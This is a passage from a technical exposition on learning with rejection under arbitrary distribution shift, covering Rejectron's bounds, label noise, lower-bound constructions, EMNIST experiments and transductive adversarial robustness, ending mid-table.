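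The main theorem in *Learning When to Stop* for finite classes of deterministic rules has the same separation. The number of labelled runs affects only the bound on how often the learner stops in the training environment, and the number of unlabelled runs affects only the bound on its extra cost in the test environment.

### What a low rejection rate on P implies for Q

There is no general limit on how many points from Q the classifier will reject, but *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that the limit on rejections from P carries over to Q to the extent that the two distributions overlap.

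One measure of overlap is the total variation distance, |P − Q|_TV. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of points. It equals 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no points in common. The rejected region is one such set, so

rej_Q(S) ≤ rej_P(S) + |P − Q|_TV.

This inequality can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels pictures of mushrooms as edible or not. The training data contain 100 equally common species. The test data contain nine of those species and one new one, each making up 10% of Q. If the classifier rejects none of the 100 familiar species, it can reject only the new one, so its rejection rate on Q is at most 10%. But the total variation distance is 0.91, because the new species contributes 0.10 and each of the other nine contributes 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The inequality therefore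 gives an upper bound of 91%. The bound is this high because it includes the increased frequency of the nine familiar species, even though the classifier accepts them.

A better bound compares the two probabilities of each point. For any number r ≥ 0, Goldwasser and colleagues show that

Pr[x ∉ S and Q(x) ≤ r·P(x)] ≤ r·rej_P(S), with x drawn from Q.

To prove it, we add up Q(x) over the rejected points that satisfy Q(x) ≤ r·P(x). The sum is at most r times the sum of P(x) over the same points, which is at most r·rej_P(S). In the mushroom example, the familiar species are at most ten times as common in the test data as in the training data, so we can take r = 10. If the rejection rate on P is zero, the classifier rejects no familiar species in the test data either.

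The worst possible S, for a given rejection rate on P, rejects the points with the highest ratio Q(x)/P(x) first. Let S* be the set of points with Q(x) ≤ r·P(x). If we add up Q(x) − r·P(x) over a rejected region, the sum is largest when the region contains exactly the points where this difference is positive, and those are the points outside S*. For every S, therefore,

rej_Q(S) − r·rej_P(S) ≤ rej_Q(S*) − r·rej_P(S*).

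If S rejects no more of P than S* does, then S rejects no more of Q than S* does. This is the tight bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, and it is essentially the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions a point came from. With r = 10, S* contains all 100 familiar species, so rej_P(S*) = 0 and rej_Q(S*) = 10%.

The displayed inequality also covers classifiers that reject some familiar species. If S rejects 2% of P, it rejects at most 10% + 10 × 2% = 30% of Q. A classifier that rejects the new species and two of the nine familiar ones reaches this limit. The total variation bound would be 93%. If S rejects 9% of P, it may reject all nine familiar species as well as the new one, which make up all of Q. The 9.9% guarantee that we calculated for d = 10 and n = 100,000 would not limit rejections on Q in this example. A low rejection rate on P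 usefully limits rejections on Q only if it is small compared with 1/r.

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) uses the same ratio to bound a different quantity. Each abstention on a test point carries a fixed penalty, and the goal is to keep the total penalty for errors and abstentions on Q low. A first version of the bound includes the total variation distance. A tighter version replaces it with D_k(P‖Q), the sum of Q(x) − k·P(x) over all points where this difference is positive. For k = 1 this is the total variation distance, and for k = 10 it is 10% in the mushroom example. The proof uses a rule that accepts a point with probability k·P(x)/Q(x), or always if this ratio is above 1. The accepted part of Q is then at most k times P at every point, so the errors in it are at most k times the errors on P.

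### If the learner knew both distributions

The set S* suggests a simpler learner. Suppose we knew P and Q and rejected every point with P(x) < ε·Q(x). The rejected points would have total probability below ε under P. At each accepted point, Q(x) is at most P(x)/ε, so the selective error on Q would be at most err_P(h)/ε, where err_P(h) is the error rate of h on P. If err_P(h) is at most ε², the rejection rate on P and the selective error on Q are both at most ε.

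Ordinary learning gives h an error rate of order d/n on P, up to a logarithmic factor. Setting ε² to this value makes ε of order √(d/n), which is also Rejectron's rate. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound from Sauer's sum limits the error rate of h on P to 0.32% with 95% confidence, so ε = 5.7%. The total of rejections and errors is then at most about 11%, compared with 29.8% for Rejectron. In this argument, knowing the distributions improves the constant and removes part of the logarithm, but the total still shrinks only as √(d/n).

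In general the learner can't estimate S* from samples. Suppose X has 10^12 points. In one case P and Q are both uniform on all of X, and in another we split X at random into two equal halves, with P uniform on one half and Q on the other. S* contains all of X in the first case and excludes Q's entire half in the second. The samples look the same in both cases until some point appears twice, which by the birthday paradox takes on the order of √|X| draws, or a million here. Rejectron avoids this problem because it only needs to find the differences between P and Q that classifiers in C can detect.

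### Why the square root is unavoidable

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which no learner can do better than order √(d/n). The class consists of the functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at exactly d integers. For a training sample of size n ≥ 2d, they choose the distributions as follows.

- P is uniform on the integers from 1 to 8n.
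- Q is uniform on the integers from 1 to k, where k = √(8dn). We ignore rounding.
- The true function f equals 1 at d integers, which we choose at random from 1 to k.

The learner may know all of this except which integers are positive. More unlabelled points from Q would not help, because Q does not depend on f and the learner could generate such points itself.

Each integer from 1 to 8n appears in the training sample with probability at most n/(8n) = 1/8. Let U be the number of integers up to k that appear in the sample, and let V be the number of positives among them. The expected value of U/k + V/d is at most 1/4, so by Markov's inequality this sum is at most 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. When that happens, at least k/2 of the integers up to k are unseen, including at least d/2 positives.

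Given the training data, every unseen integer up to k is equally likely to be positive, so there is no reason to treat them differently. If the learner does treat them differently, its expected loss is an average of the losses in the following three cases.

If the learner rejects all the unseen integers, its rejection rate on P is at least (k/2) × 1/(8n) = √(d/(32n)).

If it labels them all 0, it mislabels at least d/2 positives, each with probability 1/k under Q, so the selective error is at least d/(2k), which is also √(d/(32n)).

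If it labels them all 1, it mislabels at least k/2 − d negatives. The selective error is at least 1/2 − d/k, which is at least 1/4 because n ≥ 2d. This exceeds the loss in the other two cases.

The total is therefore at least √(d/(32n)) with probability at least 1/2, and its expected value is at least half of that, or about 0.088√(d/n). We chose f at random, so some f must give the learner an expected total at least this high.

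The square root comes from the choice of k. The table gives the expected loss from rejecting the unseen integers and the expected loss from labelling them 0 for different values of k. Here d = 10, n = 100,000 and P is uniform on 800,000 integers.

| Integers in Q (k) | Reject: rejection rate on P | Label 0: selective error on Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.88% |
| 2,828 | 0.31% | 0.31% |
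| 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.088% |
| 800,000 (Q = P) | 88% | 0.0011% |

When Q covers few integers, the learner can reject them all and still have a low rejection rate on P, where they are rare. As Q covers more integers, the ten positives make up less of Q, and eventually the learner can accept and mislabel them with little error on Q. At the worst k, the rejection rate on P under the first strategy equals the error on Q under the second. In the last row, where Q = P, labelling everything unseen as 0 gives an error of about d/(8n), which matches the usual d/n rate. Ordinary learning allows a classifier to be wrong on rare points with a total probability of order d/n. Distribution shift does harm when Q makes those points common and the learner cannot reject them while keeping its rejection rate on P low.

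### How the two rates compare

The difference between d/n and √(d/n) matters most when the target error rate is low. Ignoring logarithms and constants, halving the error rate takes twice as much data when P = Q and four times as much when Q is arbitrary. For d = 10, d/n reaches 0.1% at n = 10,000, while √(d/n) reaches it only at n = 10 million.

Goldwasser and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, with √(d/n) in place of d/n. The parallel is incomplete because the lower bound of order d/n in ordinary learning applies to every class with d ≥ 2, whereas √(d/n) is a lower bound only for some classes. If the star number s is finite, the version-space strategy has an expected total of at most s/(n + 1) for every Q. For thresholds, with s = 2 and n = 100,000, this bound is 0.002%, compared with 0.3% for √(d/n). The class used to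 prove the √(d/n) lower bound has an infinite star number.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds also differ widely. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%. The theorem guarantees a total of at most 29.8%, with 95% confidence, and the proof above shows that the expected total can be forced to at least 0.088%. The logarithm in the upper bound explains only a factor of about 3.5 in this gap.

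The lower bound and Rejectron's guarantee are both loose on the example from the proof. An exact calculation gives an expected total of about 0.30% for the best learner, which can choose between rejecting and labelling 0 after seeing how many positives the training sample contains. Rejectron also does much better than its guarantee. Two functions in the class differ on at most 20 integers, which make up 0.7% of Q. With ε = 10% and 100,000 test points, no comparison classifier comes near the threshold, so Rejectron stops in the first round and rejects nothing. Its selective error is at most 0.7%, less than a fortieth of the guaranteed total. Harder examples may exist, but this one gives no reason to expect totals near 30%.

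### How many test points are necessary

The lower bound shows that a learner needs on the order of d/ε² labelled points to keep the total below ε for every class of VC dimension d. The bound holds for any number of unlabelled points, so it does not show that the learner needs as many of those.

In the transductive setting, Goldwasser and colleagues settle this with a second lower bound. If the learner has n training points and m test points, both at least 4d, an adversary can make the expected total of the rejection rate on z and the error rate on the submitted test set at least a constant times

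√(d / min(m, n)).

So n and m must both be at least of order d/ε². The bound on n follows from the previous example, because the adversary can ignore z and submit m draws from Q. The proof of the bound on m uses a test set that the adversary builds from z.

Let P again be uniform on the integers from 1 to 8n, but now place the d positives at random in that range. The adversary takes about √(md) different negatives from z that are not in the training sample, and about d/2 unseen positives. It repeats each of these points equally often until they nearly fill the test set, then fills the remaining places with copies of one easily labeled integer outside the range. The learner can't tell the repeated positives from the repeated negatives.

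For d = 10, m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the adversary uses 100 negatives and five positives, with nine copies of each. If the learner rejects all of them, it rejects 100 of the 1,000 points in z, a rate of 10%. If it labels them all 0, it makes 45 errors, a rate of 4.5%, and if it labels them all 1, it makes 900. A learner with only 1,000 test points therefore has an expected total of about 4.5% at best. More training points would not help, as long as we widen the range of P in proportion. With 100,000 test points, the adversary would use 1,000 negatives and five positives with 99 copies of each, and labelling them all 0 would give an error rate of only 0.5%.

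This adversary must see z and the training sample, so the argument does not apply to PQ learning, where the test points are drawn independently from Q. The known upper bound on the number of test points needed in PQ learning is of order d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a lower bound of order √(1/n) + 1/m on the total is probably provable, which would require only on the order of 1/ε test points. It is not known where the necessary number falls between these two values.

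*Learning When to Stop* cites the 2020 lower bound as proof that, for labelled points and deterministic rules, 1/ε² is the right order of sample size. The paper also proves that rules with random outputs can require more. In its construction, the expert whose actions the learner copies may choose at random between two actions. For every ε up to 1/16, a learner that picks its rule from the candidates needs at least on the order of d/ε³ labelled examples to keep both the expected rejection rate on P and the expected extra cost on Q at or below ε. Here d is the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, not the VC dimension. The bound holds even for a single decision and a learner that knows P and Q. At ε = 1%, going from 1/ε² to 1/ε³ means 100 times as many labelled examples, apart from constants.

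## Noisy labels

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true function f fits all the training labels. Real labels contain mistakes, so often no classifier in C fits them all, and one that does may not be f. ERM may therefore return an h that differs from f on some training points. The proof that Rejectron makes few errors then fails, because it needs f to be a candidate in every round, and with the weight Λ = n + 1, Rejectron never chooses a classifier that differs from h on a training point.

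Suppose 10 of the 1,000 training points in the earlier one-point example lie at q, where f is 1, and are all wrongly labeled 0. The zero function fits every training label, so ERM may return it as h. The test set again contains 300 copies of q. The function that is 1 at q differs from h on 30% of the test points and 1% of the training points, so with Λ = 1,001 its score is 0.3 − 1,001 × 0.01 = −9.71. Rejectron stops immediately, accepts everything and mislabels all 300 copies. With Λ = 10, the score would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and for ε = 0.1 Rejectron would reject q, including the ten training points there. An algorithm that tolerates wrong labels must be able to reject some training points, so the bounds for rules that reject none no longer apply.

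The harm from label noise depends on whether more data can correct it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse both random mistakes, which a learner can average out, and systematic ones like those at q, which persist with more data.

### Massart noise

In the Massart noise model, x is drawn from P and its label f(x) is flipped with probability η(x). This probability can vary from point to point, and an adversary may choose it, but it never exceeds a limit η below 1/2, so the correct label is always more likely than the wrong one. Errors on Q are still measured against f, because predictions should match the target function and not the noise, as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* explains.

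Let g be any classifier. Where g agrees with f, the two are equally likely to disagree with the noisy label. Where they differ, f disagrees with the label with probability η(x) and g with probability 1 − η(x), which is larger by at least 1 − 2η. The noisy error rate of g therefore exceeds that of f by at least (1 − 2η) · err_P(g), where err_P(g) is the probability that g differs from f. So f has the lowest noisy error rate, and any classifier with a noisy error rate close to this agrees with f on most of P.

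Goldwasser and colleagues first clean the training labels. The learner collects N extra noisy examples, runs ERM on them to get a classifier ĥ, and replaces the n original labels with ĥ's predictions. If ĥ agrees with f on all n points, the new labels are correct and Rejectron can run as before, with Λ = n + 1.

All n labels have to be right at once. If ĥ differs from f with probability at most δ/(2n), the chance of any wrong label among the n points is at most δ/2, which leaves δ/2 for the chance that ERM does worse than expected. The noisy error rate of ĥ must then be within δ(1 − 2η)/(2n) of the lowest possible. By the standard bound for ERM, getting within γ of the lowest rate takes on the order of d/γ² examples, plus a term for the failure probability. The number of extra examples is therefore of order

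dn² / (δ²(1 − 2η)²).

(The term for the failure probability should also contain n², which the printed formula leaves out.)

For d = 10, n = 10,000, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ĥ may differ from f on at most 2.5 points in a million. The formula then gives 625 billion extra labelled examples, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 clean labels, Rejectron then guarantees a rejection rate of at most 29% on P and a selective error of at most 57% on Q.

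Much of this increase in N comes from using a bound for ERM that allows any kind of noise. Massart and Nédélec proved in 2006 that under Massart noise the excess error of ERM falls roughly as d/((1 − 2η)N), rather than as √(d/N). With their result, N only needs to be of order dn/(δ(1 − 2η)²), up to a logarithmic factor. This is about 3 million in the example, again without constants.

### The weight Λ

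In the semi-agnostic setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, P and Q are distributions of labelled points (x, y), and the labels need not come from any function, but some f in C has an error rate of at most η on P and at most η′ on Q. The selective error on Q is now the probability that the classifier accepts x and h(x) differs from y. Without an f that does well on both distributions, the training labels might carry no information about the test labels.

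For learning without distribution shift, Wiener and El-Yaniv replaced the version space with the set of classifiers whose training error is close to the lowest. Lowering Λ in Rejectron similarly lets comparison classifiers disagree with h on more training points. In each completed round, the comparison classifier's score exceeds ε, so if it differs from h on u training points, it must also differ on more than Λu + εn accepted test points. A larger Λ helps keep training points from being rejected but makes test points harder to reject. The learner still finds each comparison classifier with one ERM call, in which every training point has weight Λ.

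At most a fraction 1/Λ of the training points are rejected. To prove this, let u_t be the number of training points on which c_t differs from h, and v_t the number of test points that are newly rejected in round t. Since h scores zero, the best candidate scores at least zero, so v_t ≥ Λu_t. Each test point is newly rejected at most once, so the v_t sum to at most n, and the u_t sum to at most n/Λ. Every rejected training point counts towards at least one u_t, so at most n/Λ training points are rejected.

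The proof uses no probability and holds for any labels and any test set. Its bound can be tightened slightly, because each completed round rejects more than Λu_t + εn test points. After T ≥ 1 rounds, the rejected share of the training sample is below (1 − Tε)/Λ.

The bound on errors again comes from the score of f when the algorithm stops. This score is at most ε, so the share of test points that Rejectron accepts and on which h and f differ is at most

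ε + Λ × (share of training points on which h and f differ).

Let a be the share of training labels that f gets wrong. ERM minimizes training error, so its output h gets at most the same share wrong. Wherever h and f differ on a training point, at least one of them disagrees with the label, so they differ on at most a share 2a of the training sample. If f gets a share b of the test labels wrong, the selective error on the test set is therefore at most ε + 2Λa + b.

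### Bounds for fresh points

For the honest sample z, we use the random-split inequality with α = 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every submitted test set, the rejection rate on z is at most

2/Λ + (9/(2n)) [d(T + 1) ln(2n) + ln(1/δ)],

where T is an upper limit on the number of rounds. For d = 10, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05, Λ = 10 and ε = 10%, this is 20% + 5.5%. If f gets 1% of the training labels wrong, the selective error on the test set is at most 30% plus the share of test labels that f gets wrong.

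For the rate on P itself, the relative-deviation bound gives

rej_P(S) ≤ max(2/Λ, 16L/n), with L = d(T + 1) ln(2n) + ln(8/δ).

Goldwasser and colleagues require ε to be at least 4√((d ln(2n) + ln(24/δ))/n), which makes 16L/n at most 2ε. They then state the bound as the sum 2/Λ + 2ε, although the larger of the two terms is enough. The same doubling applies to errors. After allowing for f to do somewhat worse on the samples than on the distributions, they obtain

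err_Q(h|S) ≤ 8Λη + 2η′ + Λε² + 3ε.

Apart from the terms with ε and η′, the two limits are 2/Λ and 8Λη. Their product is 16η for every Λ, so a learner can lower one only by raising the other. Setting Λ = 1/√(8η + ε²) gives the main result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

rej_P(S) ≤ 4√(2η) + 4ε* and err_Q(h|S) ≤ 2√(2η) + 2η′ + 4ε*,

where ε* = 4√((d ln(2n) + ln(48/δ))/n).

The sampling term 4ε* vanishes as n grows, but the terms with η remain. The table gives the limits for unlimited data when η′ = η, and a lower bound on the total that we discuss below.

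| η | Λ | Rejection rate on P, at most | Selective error on Q, at most | Expected total, at least √(η/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 56.6% | 30.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 11.2 | 17.9% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 35.4 | 5.7% | 2.8% | 0.35% |

The sampling term, 4ε*, is also large. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is 57% at n = 100,000, 20% at a million and 6.7% at ten million. With η = η′ = 0 and n = 100,000, the result only limits rejections to 57%, compared with 9.9% in the realizable theorem, although Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as slightly worse than their realizable guarantee. With η = 1% and the same n, the two terms of the rejection bound add up to more than 100%. The larger term of 2/Λ + 2ε* alone is 63%.

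### The √η barrier

If P = Q, a learner can accept everything, and with enough data ERM has an error rate close to η. For arbitrary Q, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an expected total of rejections and errors below √(η/8), however much data it has. Their proof again takes C to be the class of functions that are 1 at a single integer.

- Let k be √(2/η), rounded down. P gives probability η/2 to each of the integers from 1 to k and the rest to k + 1. All training labels are 0.
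- Q is uniform on the integers from 1 to k.
- The function f is 1 at one of these k integers, which we choose at random, and the test labels follow f.

So f has an error rate of η/2 on P and zero on Q. The training data look the same for every choice of f, so the learner can't tell which of the k integers is positive. If it rejects them all, the rejection rate on P is kη/2. If it labels them all 0, the selective error on Q is 1/k. For η = 1%, k is 14, so these losses are 7% and 7.1%. Labelling them all 1 is far worse. The bound of 3.5% is lower than these losses because it allows for the rounding of k.

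The example uses only half of the permitted noise. If P instead gives ten integers a probability of 1% each, rejecting one of them adds 1% to the rejection rate on P. Labelling it 0 adds 1% to the error on Q on average, because it is the positive integer with probability 1/10 and the mistake then adds 1/10 to the error. Labelling it 1 adds 9% on average. The expected total of the rejection rate and the error is therefore at least 10%, and in general it is at least √η when 1/√η is a whole number.

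Rejectron achieves this 10% if the samples match their distributions. Let h be 1 at some integer outside the support of P and Q. Each function that is 1 at one of the ten integers differs from h on 10% of the test points and 1% of the training points, so its score is 0.1 − 0.01Λ. With Λ = 3.5 and a small ε, Rejectron rejects all ten integers and makes no errors, but with Λ above 10 it accepts them all and has an error rate of 10%.

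At η = 1%, the theorem allows rejections and errors to total 87%, about 25 times the stated lower bound of 3.5%, but most of this gap comes from looseness in the proofs. With unlimited data, sample rates equal true rates, so the doublings for fresh points are unnecessary. Rejections are at most 1/Λ, and errors are at most 2Λη + η′ plus an arbitrarily small ε. Setting Λ = 1/√(2η) gives a total of 2√(2η) + η′, or about 29% for η = η′ = 1%. The best achievable guarantee therefore lies between 10% and 29%.

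More careful proofs can't remove the square root. If only one label in 10,000 is wrong, the worst-case total is at least 1%, a hundred times the noise rate. If 1% of a system's training labels are systematically wrong, the worst-case guarantee is too weak for most purposes. These figures are for the worst Q, and the total may be far smaller for others.

A learner that must keep its rejection rate low makes more errors. Suppose its rejection rate on P must not exceed r, and P gives probability η to each of 2r/η integers. The learner can reject at most half of them, so the one labelled positive is among the rest with probability at least 1/2, and the expected error is at least η/(4r). Klivans and colleagues note this trade-off for their 2026 reduction. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gives algorithms with an error of order λ/r, where λ is the lowest combined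 error on P and Q of any single member of C, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar ratio.

### Why the learner must know η

The bounds for a given Λ hold whether or not the learner knows η, but choosing a suitable Λ requires a value for η. Suppose the true value is 1%, but the learner assumes 0.01% and sets Λ = 35. In the example at the start, where q makes up 1% of the training sample, Rejectron then rejects q only if q makes up more than 35% + ε of the test set, so an adversary can cause errors on at least 35% of test points. If the learner instead assumes 1% when the true value is 0.01%, it sets Λ = 3.5, and the bound on the rejection rate is 57%, whereas Λ = 35 would have given 5.7%.

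The learner could detect a high rejection rate using held-out points, but it can't determine η from the training data. In the lower-bound example, all training labels are 0 and some one-point function fits them perfectly, so the lowest training error is zero for every η. An expert could relabel a sample from P to estimate how many training labels are wrong. The learner still can't test the assumption that some member of C fits both P and Q, because it has no labels from Q.

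## Selecting without labels, and experiments with trained classifiers

Rejectron needs training labels to find h, and each comparison classifier must match h on the training points. Goldwasser and colleagues also give an unsupervised version, URejectron, which chooses S without labels. In each round, it searches C for two classifiers, c and c′, that agree on every training point and disagree on as many accepted test points as possible. If they disagree on more than εn of these test points, URejectron rejects every point of X on which they disagree and starts another round. Otherwise it stops.

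The user trains h separately. If h belongs to C and fits all the training labels, then h and the true function f agree on the training points. They were therefore a candidate pair in the last round, so they differ on at most εn accepted test points. This holds for every f in C, so a platform that labels the same messages once for spam and once for threats could use one S for both tasks, as long as C contains both true functions.

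The guarantee, Theorem 5.6 in *Beyond Perturbations*, limits the selective error on the test set and the rejection rate on the honest sample z to the same value as Rejectron's,

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

and the limit on errors now holds for every f in C at once.

The two algorithms share this formula, but URejectron can produce more rejection patterns. After T rounds, the labels from 2T classifiers determine which points it rejects, so there are at most (2n)^(2dT) patterns on 2n points. Rejectron uses only T + 1 classifiers, which gives at most (2n)^(d(T+1)). The exponents are equal for one round, but URejectron's is nearly twice as large for many rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues replace both with 2d/ε, so their bound is the same for the two algorithms. For d = 10, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and nine completed rounds, the exact counts limit the rejection rate on z to 25.8% for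 URejectron and 14.3% for Rejectron.

### A harder search and more rejections

To find the best pair, URejectron uses the same artificial data set as Rejectron, except that it labels all training points 0 and all accepted test points 1. It then looks for the pair whose disagreement region fits these labels best. This requires more than ERM for C, because the ERM algorithm must work for the class of all disagreement regions. If C consists of thresholds, the regions are intervals. If C consists of half-planes, the regions include strips between parallel lines and pairs of opposite wedges. A fast algorithm for half-planes doesn't automatically handle these shapes.

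Goldwasser and colleagues explain why it is not enough to train a single member of C to tell training points from test points and reject whatever it classifies as a test point, though this would be simpler. No half-plane can cut off a dense cluster of test points that has training points on both sides of it, but a strip containing no training points can.

URejectron also rejects points whose labels are certain. In the earlier interval example, the training points took only the values 1, 2, 9 and 11 (negative) and 4, 5 and 6 (positive). Suppose 300 of 1,000 test points are at 5.5, 200 at 2.5, 150 at 8, and the rest at training values, with ε = 0.1. Every interval that fits the labels contains 5.5, so Rejectron accepts the points there and rejects only the 350 at 2.5 and 8. URejectron can't use the labels at 5 and 6. A tiny interval around 5.5 and another around 2.5 agree on all training points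 and disagree on 500 test points, so URejectron rejects those 500 in round 1 and the 150 at 8 in round 2.

The extra rejections occur because S has to work for every f in C, including functions inconsistent with the training labels. They do not raise the rejection rate on P here, because both algorithms accept all seven training values.

### The handwritten letters of 2020

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They chose eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) and used 7,000 images of each for training, 56,000 in all. Another 3,000 images of each letter made up half of each 48,000-image test set.

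The other half of the adversarial test set came from eight images. For each letter, the adversary took the first reserved image that a trained classifier mislabelled and made 3,000 near-copies, changing one pixel in each by at most 4 of 256 intensity levels. The other half of the second test set consisted of the same letters in capitals.

The simplified algorithm runs for one round and does not search for pairs in C. It trains a second classifier, a distinguisher, to tell training images from test images, and rejects every image whose score falls below a threshold τ. A distinguisher that matched the true frequencies would give an ordinary lower-case letter a 70% chance of being a training image, because the training set has 56,000 such letters and the test set has 24,000. It would give a capital or a near-copy a chance close to zero, so any threshold between these values would separate the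 ordinary letters from the capitals and near-copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran the test with a random forest, which had an error rate of 3.6% on P without rejection, and with a small neural network, which had 1.3%. They plotted the rejection rate on P against the error rate among accepted test images and found that a suitable threshold made both rates low.

The experiments compared the method with SelectiveNet, a neural network that Geifman and El-Yaniv designed in 2019 to learn classification and rejection together. SelectiveNet is trained only on samples from P and does not use the test set.

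| Data | Rejection rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters from P | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Test set with capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Test set with near-copies | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet rejected many capitals but treated the near-copies much like ordinary letters. Its rejection rate on P was high partly because it was set to label about 70% of points.

The figure of 76.78% probably describes the near-copies alone, because it is too high to be an error rate on the whole mixed test set. Half of that set is ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never mislabels. Even if it accepted and mislabelled every near-copy, these errors would make up only 50% of the set, or about 66% of the images it accepts.

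The experiment confirms that an adversary can repeat a few mistakes to defeat a selector that ignores the test points. It also shows that a distinguisher can detect this repetition in an easy case. But it doesn't test Theorem 5.6, because a thresholded distinguisher may reject some training points, and the region it rejects may not come from pairs in C.

One referee of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues considered the distinguisher a baseline and wanted the full algorithm compared with it. The referee also thought the near-copies were too easy to identify and suggested blending pairs of misclassified images instead. After reading the reply, the referee still wanted a test of the full algorithm, at least on toy data, and left the score unchanged. This criticism seems right to us, since with 3,000 copies of each image, almost any method that uses the test set would detect them.

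### Why the bound is empty for a neural network

Suppose we ran the full URejectron on the 56,000 training letters and as many test images, with δ = 0.05. Then ε* is at most 10% only if d is at most 16. Once d exceeds 1,669, ε* is above 100% and the theorem is useless. Using Sauer's sum in place of (2n)^d helps only a little. Even for a single round, the limit on rejections passes 100% once d reaches about 4,700.

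Neural networks have much larger VC dimensions. Researchers have known since 2016 that standard image networks can fit all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, after someone has replaced the labels with random ones. Sauer's lemma turns this into an estimate of d. If a class produces more than half of the 2^m labellings of m points, then

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) > 2^(m−1),

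which requires d ≥ m/2. A network that can fit most random 0/1 labellings of 50,000 images therefore has a VC dimension of at least 25,000.

With d = 25,000 and n = 50,000, the square-root term of ε* is

√(2 × 25,000 × 16.6 / 50,000) ≈ 4.1,

so the theorem limits errors and rejections to 410%. Reducing ε* to 10% would take about 140 million training images and as many test images, and more if d is larger than this minimum. The failure lies in the bound and does not imply that a trained network rejects many ordinary images. The bound covers every function that the network could represent, including those that fit random labels, whereas training on real labels may reach only a small and well-behaved part of them.

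The rejection rate of the simplified algorithm needs no such bound, because τ is the only choice left after training, and thresholds on a score have VC dimension 1. With 5,000 held-out letters, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a uniform-convergence result for thresholds, guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed rejection rates for all thresholds at once are within 1.9 percentage points of the true rates on P. The letters must be new to the distinguisher because a flexible one can memorise its training images and give them all high scores.

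A developer can't check the error rate on Q in this way without labels from Q. The theorem would be most useful for this error rate, but it gives no information about it for a network of this size.

### Small alterations to every image

Later tests used images that each had their own small alteration. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) applied URejectron to photographs of traffic signs, with an 18-layer network as the classifier. URejectron worked as expected against PGD, a standard algorithm for finding small changes that make a network err, but failed against another such algorithm, the Carlini–Wagner attack. It also rejected all slightly brightened images, although the network still labelled them correctly.

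Rejecting the bright images is consistent with Theorem 5.6, which limits rejections only on unaltered points. Like the test points at 5.5 in the interval example, these images are easy to label but also easy to distinguish from the training data.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) also study small alterations theoretically in *Two Heads are Better than One*. An adversary may move each test point by at most r. The learner makes an error if it accepts and mislabels a point, or if it rejects a point that the adversary did not move. A bound on this error therefore also bounds false rejections.

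For a learner that can reject but does not see the test set, their bound is of order

(2^D log n + log(1/δ)) / n.

Here D is the VC dimension of a class with one function for each selective classifier. Each function takes a point, an altered version of it and the true label, and equals 1 if the selective classifier makes an error. If the classifiers have VC dimension d_c and the rejection rules have VC dimension d_r, D is at most of order (d_c + d_r) log(d_c + d_r).

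The exponential comes from a step in the proof that exchanges the roles of points and classifiers. Each triple of point, alteration and label becomes a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every selective classifier. By a 1983 result of Patrick Assouad, the VC dimension of these rules is less than 2^(D+1). Palumbo and colleagues use this result to bound how many training examples are enough to reconstruct the learner's output. This is only an upper bound, so it does not show that rejection alone needs that much data.

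If the learner can also see the unlabelled test set, the bound becomes

(d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n,

where d is the VC dimension of C. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.18%. The exponential bound with D = 10 is about 17% if we ignore constants, and with D = 20 it is far above 100%. Rejectron's guarantee for the same d, n and δ was 5.9% for each rate.

The proof uses a point z′ one third of the way from the original point to the altered one. The learner's classifier h gives a constant label within r/3 of z′, and the learner rejects the altered point if h changes its label within r/3 of that point. The altered point is at most 2r/3 from z′, so the balls of radius r/3 around the two points meet. If the learner accepts the altered point, h is constant on both balls and gives both points the same label. The learner can therefore mislabel an accepted point only if h is wrong at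 z′, and an earlier result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro limits how often that happens. If the adversary left the point alone, z′ is the point itself, so the learner accepts it.

This improves on √(d/n) without contradicting the earlier lower bound, because the adversary there can submit any points. The result here also assumes that some classifier in C stays correct when every point moves by up to 2r/3. Even then, the learner may find no suitable h, because it doesn't know the original points and so must require h to give a constant label within r of every altered point. A suitable h is guaranteed to exist only if some classifier in C stays correct when points move by up to 2r, which is the same assumption that learners without rejection need.

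### Testing the combination

The theory led Palumbo and colleagues to a practical method, TLDR. It trains a network on the labelled images and the altered test images so that the network's predictions stay constant near each image. TLDR then rejects an image if PGD finds another within a distance of r/4 that the network labels differently.

They attacked it with an adapted version of GMSA, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021). The attacker trains its own copy of the defence on the current altered images, changes the images to defeat all copies trained so far, and repeats. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Robust accuracy is the share of images without an error as defined above, so a rejected altered image counts as a success.

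| Method | MNIST: robust accuracy | MNIST: rejected | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered images | 89.7% | – | 44.8% | – |
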